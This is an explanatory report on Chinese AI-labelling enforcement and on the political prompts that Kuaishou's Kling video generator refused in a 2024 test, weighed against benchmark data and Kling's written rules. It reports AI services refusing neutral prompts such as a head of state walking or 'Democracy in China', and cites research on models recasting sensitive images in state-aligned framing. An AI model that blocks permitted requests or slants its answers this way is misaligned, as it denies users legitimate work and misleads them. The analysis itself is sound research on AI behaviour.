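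Authorities have also acted against people who post unlabelled AI content, removing more than 98,000 accounts, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). In July the CAC confirmed that short-video platforms had acted on labelling failures under a May 2026 policy, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures* records.

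The largest figures come from a wider campaign against AI misuse, which also covers impersonation, false information and harm to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These totals do not show how many cases involved missing labels. They are also hard to compare with the July figures in Merits & Tree's digest, which lists more than six million items removed in the campaign's first phase alone. The counts may cover different periods or types of content.

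In the September announcement, the CAC listed Kuaishou among the platforms that had strengthened their detection systems. Kuaishou runs both Kling and one of the apps where people post Kling clips, so it should recognise its own metadata more easily than a competitor's, provided the file still contains it.

### What labelling can achieve

In a question-and-answer statement published with the Labelling Measures, the CAC said labels should help people recognise false information and show which content is AI-made, who made it and where it came from. The regulator also wanted to keep costs down, and did not make watermarks in multimedia files compulsory because they are still technically difficult or could be expensive for companies.

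Critics doubt that the system works well. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* reports that unlabelled AI videos are abundant on Chinese social media. Clips from foreign generators are popular there but lack the metadata that Chinese platforms look for. Platforms also compete for users, so none wants to be the strictest. The article is based on the author's own browsing, not a measured sample, so it shows that unlabelled clips are easy to find but not their share of AI videos.

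ChinaTalk also argues that enforcement is tiny compared with the amount of video online. Before the 2026 Lunar New Year, the CAC announced that it had removed more than 540,000 illegal AI items and acted against over 13,000 accounts. ChinaTalk compares this with the number of videos posted each day on TikTok and Meta's platforms. This is a poor comparison because those services are foreign and most of their videos are not illegal AI content. The removal totals do not show what share of unlabelled AI clips on Chinese platforms is caught by regulators or platforms, which would be a useful figure.

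The article's other example is ByteDance, whose Seedance 2.0 video generator attracted users partly with watermark-free downloads. The offer could be lawful despite appearing to defy the labelling rules. Article 9 allows copies without watermarks on request, so ByteDance could comply by making users responsible for labelling, keeping the required records and leaving the metadata in place. The same would apply to Kling's mainland service.

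## Which political prompts Kling has refused

The contracts and Chinese law give Kling plenty of grounds to refuse political videos. Almost all the evidence of what it has refused comes from one small test that Kyle Wiggers, a reporter at the technology news site TechCrunch, ran in July 2024.

Digital Trends' *This new AI video generator just completely outdid Sora* (2024) lists three prompts that failed: "Democracy in China", a request for President Xi Jinping walking down the street, and a request for the Tiananmen Square protests, the pro-democracy demonstrations that the Chinese army crushed in 1989. Each returned a nonspecific error message. Kling appeared to check the wording of prompts but not uploaded images.

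Wiggers tested a very early version of Kling. Kuaishou launched version 1.0 worldwide on 24 July 2024, according to The Decoder (2024), and TechCrunch published the test that same week. At the time, Kling made five-second clips that users could extend a few seconds at a time.

Digital Watch's *China’s new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship* lists the same three prompts but appears to summarise TechCrunch's report, so it does not count as a second test.

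### What the 2024 test can show

The international service probably had a political prompt filter when it opened. Kling was very slow that week, and Digital Trends reports waits of 15 minutes or more for a single clip, so a vague error could have been a technical fault. But random faults would be unlikely to hit three subjects that are so sensitive in China.

Xi's name or office likely triggered the refusal, since Kling clearly allowed videos of people walking down a street. A month earlier, Yang (2024), writing in *China Report*, a newsletter from MIT Technology Review, had asked the domestic version for a stylish woman walking down a Tokyo street and got the clip on the first attempt.

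The test can't show how broad the filter was. It covered few prompts on one day, and the published accounts don't give the number of attempts for each, so Kling may not have refused them every time. The accounts also include no matching prompts about other countries, such as "Democracy in India" or the French president walking down the same street, so it is hard to tell whether Kling was filtering Chinese politics, politics in general or the names of public figures.

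A larger study from the same year suggests that Kling may have blocked public figures regardless of nationality. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested video generators with prompts designed to produce unsafe videos in 12 categories, and had both volunteers and an AI model judge the results. In the public figures category, a video counted as unsafe if it used a real person's likeness without permission. The table shows the share of videos that the volunteers judged unsafe.

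| Service | Country | Public figures | Political sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | China | 0% | 18.6% |
| Vidu | China | 53.8% | 23.4% |
| Ying | China | 71.5% | 12.0% |
| Runway Gen-3 | United States | 100% | 62.7% |
| Pika | United States | 96.4% | 14.3% |

Kling produced no likenesses of public figures, while every other service in the table produced them at least half the time. If Kling was blocking all well-known people, its refusal to show Xi might have had little to do with Chinese politics. But such a block would not explain why Kling refused "Democracy in China", a prompt that names nobody.

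The political scores are harder to interpret. The category includes insulting depictions of politicians, sensitive historical events and hate symbols, and the study does not break down the results by country. It also counts unsafe videos rather than refusals, so a low score could mean that a service blocked the prompt, made something harmless, or was not capable of depicting what the prompt described. The last explanation seems unlikely for Kling, because its unsafe rate for disturbing content was 82.4%.

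Pika's low political score is a reason not to read too much into Kling's. Miao and colleagues attribute Pika's score to a text detector that refuses requests containing politically sensitive keywords. An American company was therefore filtering political wording too, although the study does not show whether the two services blocked the same subjects. It is also unclear whether the researchers, who were based in Beijing, used Kling's domestic or international service.

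### Kling since 2024

No journalist, academic or rights group appears to have rerun TechCrunch's prompts on Kling and published the results in 2025 or 2026, in English or Chinese. Kling's current political filtering is therefore undocumented.

The closest thing to a later test is The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), which compared Kling 2.5 with three competitors on nine prompts. One prompt asked for a politician in a suit dancing the Macarena. Kling accepted it, while OpenAI's Sora 2 rejected the original wording, citing a possible resemblance to a real person. The prompt didn't specify the politician's name or country, and the testers submitted each prompt only once, so the result shows little more than that the word "politician" did not trigger a refusal on that occasion.

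Kling has also changed a great deal. 差评's *我让香蕉猫去北极拍恐怖片，Kling 4.0还真给拍出来了…* (2026), a hands-on review by a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Kling 4.0 went live in October 2026 and can work from a user's rough drawing of a scene. Kuaishou may have changed its checks along with the model. A filter that looked only at prompt wording in 2024 may now cover other kinds of input, or Kuaishou could equally have dropped some of the old blocks.

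Research on other Chinese systems also suggests that the 2024 result may no longer hold. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports 21,708 trials of nine models that answer questions about images. Newer generations refused less often and more often described sensitive images in terms that matched the Chinese government's position.

A video generator could change in a similar way. It might respond to a prompt about the Tiananmen protests with a pleasant clip of tourists in the square, and a tester who counted only error messages would record that as a success. There is no evidence that Kling does this, but a new test would need to check the videos as well as the refusals.

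It would also need comparison prompts, which the 2024 accounts lack. Fortune (2026) describes a suitable design used by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board gave ten commercial AI models identical political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Thailand and Turkey.

A tester could ask Kling for separate videos of several heads of state walking down the same street, with an unnamed president as a control, and repeat each request on different days. If Kling refused every named leader, the obvious explanation would be a general rule on public figures. If it refused only Xi, that would be much stronger evidence of China-specific filtering. Running the same prompts in Chinese and English on both the domestic and international sites would show whether the two services differ.

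### Whether the written rules cover these prompts

Kling AI's current Community Guidelines came more than two years after the test, and even the oldest dated international terms are newer than the test. Comparing the refusals with these documents can therefore show whether Kling could justify the same refusals today, but not which rule, if any, it applied at the time.

A neutral, labelled clip of a head of state walking down a street does not incite anyone to overthrow a government, make a false claim about an election, or impersonate an official body. It also falls outside the clause on reputation and likeness, which covers insults, threats and similar attacks. The Guidelines do encourage users to respect other people's likeness rights and to make "authentic, reliable, and fact-based content", but this appears in a section of general principles, separate from the list of prohibited conduct.

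The ban on fabricated information could apply if someone passed the clip off as real, for example by posting it as proof that a leader who has been missing from public view for a month is in good health. Nothing in the prompt suggests such a plan, so the ban is a poor basis for refusing to generate the video.

The only remaining rule is the catch-all in item 4 of the political group, which the clip would breach wherever local law forbids depicting a leader without permission. Elsewhere, Kling would have to argue that the clip endangers national security or social stability. That seems far-fetched for a clip of a person walking, but neither term is defined, so Kling could still cite the clause if it were determined to refuse.

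"Democracy in China" does not clearly break any specific ban either, since a video about it could praise or criticise the Chinese system. The Tiananmen prompt comes a little closer to breaking one because a film might show violence or mock the victims, but a sober reconstruction of the protests would do neither.

The Terms of Service ban on political purposes doesn't fit well either, because the wording of the three prompts doesn't show their purpose. They could come from a campaigner, a history teacher or a journalist checking the filter. The mainland privacy policy's ban on political input is the closest match. All three prompts would break it, but it does not bind international users and may not have existed in July 2024.

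The Guidelines do not require Kling to give a reason for refusing a prompt, so someone who sees only a vague error may not realise there is anything to appeal.

### Why Kling might filter outside China

Kuaishou does not appear to have commented publicly on the refusals, so its motives are a matter of inference.

Digital Watch attributes the filtering to pressure from the Chinese government. According to Digital Trends, the Financial Times reported shortly before Kling's worldwide launch that China's internet regulator, the CAC, would test Chinese AI systems on sensitive subjects, including criticism of Xi and the Communist Party. Digital Watch says companies had to prepare their models to give "safe" answers to thousands of questions.

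This explains why Kuaishou would build a filter, but not why it would use it on someone in Canada. The Interim Measures would not apply there, and the older deep synthesis rules might not either. Kuaishou might have applied the domestic standard everywhere to be safe, without believing the law required it.

Kling was available only in China for its first seven weeks, and reusing its existing moderation checks would have been the quickest way to launch abroad. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese chatbot services block material with filters that are separate from the model. If Kling has a similar design, Kuaishou could choose to give foreign users a different filter without retraining the video model.

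In June 2024, Yang found that Kling could not process prompts written entirely in English. The prompts in the July test are reported in English, so by then the system could detect sensitive subjects in that language. Kuaishou may have extended its filter to English, or the service may have translated prompts into Chinese before checking them. Translation would fit a hurried launch better.

Other Chinese services have applied political limits outside China. In a Reporters Without Borders test, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, three Chinese chatbots followed Beijing's official narratives even though the accounts were set to New York. The testers used simplified Chinese, which may have affected the results. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* reports that state-aligned framing depends heavily on the use of Chinese, at least in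 models that interpret images.

Kling looks less like an isolated case in light of a TechCrunch report from April 2025. Sand AI, a Chinese start-up, had released its Magi-1 video model under an open licence, but the version on its own website appeared to block uploaded images that might anger Chinese regulators, according to *A Chinese AI video startup appears to be blocking politically sensitive images*, Nana Bianca's repost of the report's opening. Kling's refusals concerned the wording of prompts, so the two companies may have used different kinds of filter.

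A company might refuse to depict real politicians simply to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. American services vary widely in how much they restrict such depictions. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok allowed anything while Sora was highly restricted. Kling's zero for public figures in the 2024 benchmark fits this explanation well.

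Blocking whole subjects is harder to justify commercially. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese video services will struggle to win users abroad if they restrict content too heavily, because those users expect the creative freedom that foreign competitors offer. But a widely shared Kling video of Tiananmen could cause Kuaishou serious trouble at home, even if it broke no Chinese law. The company may reasonably have decided that avoiding this risk mattered more than disappointing a few foreign users.

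Fortune reports that in the Oversight Board's tests, American models also sometimes applied other countries' political restrictions to users who lived elsewhere.

A shared filter seems the most likely explanation for the 2024 refusals as a group, though a general block on public figures may explain the one about Xi. A shared filter would be a weaker explanation if Kling 4.0 still refused "Democracy in China" on the international site, because Kuaishou has now had more than two years to build a separate filter for foreign users.
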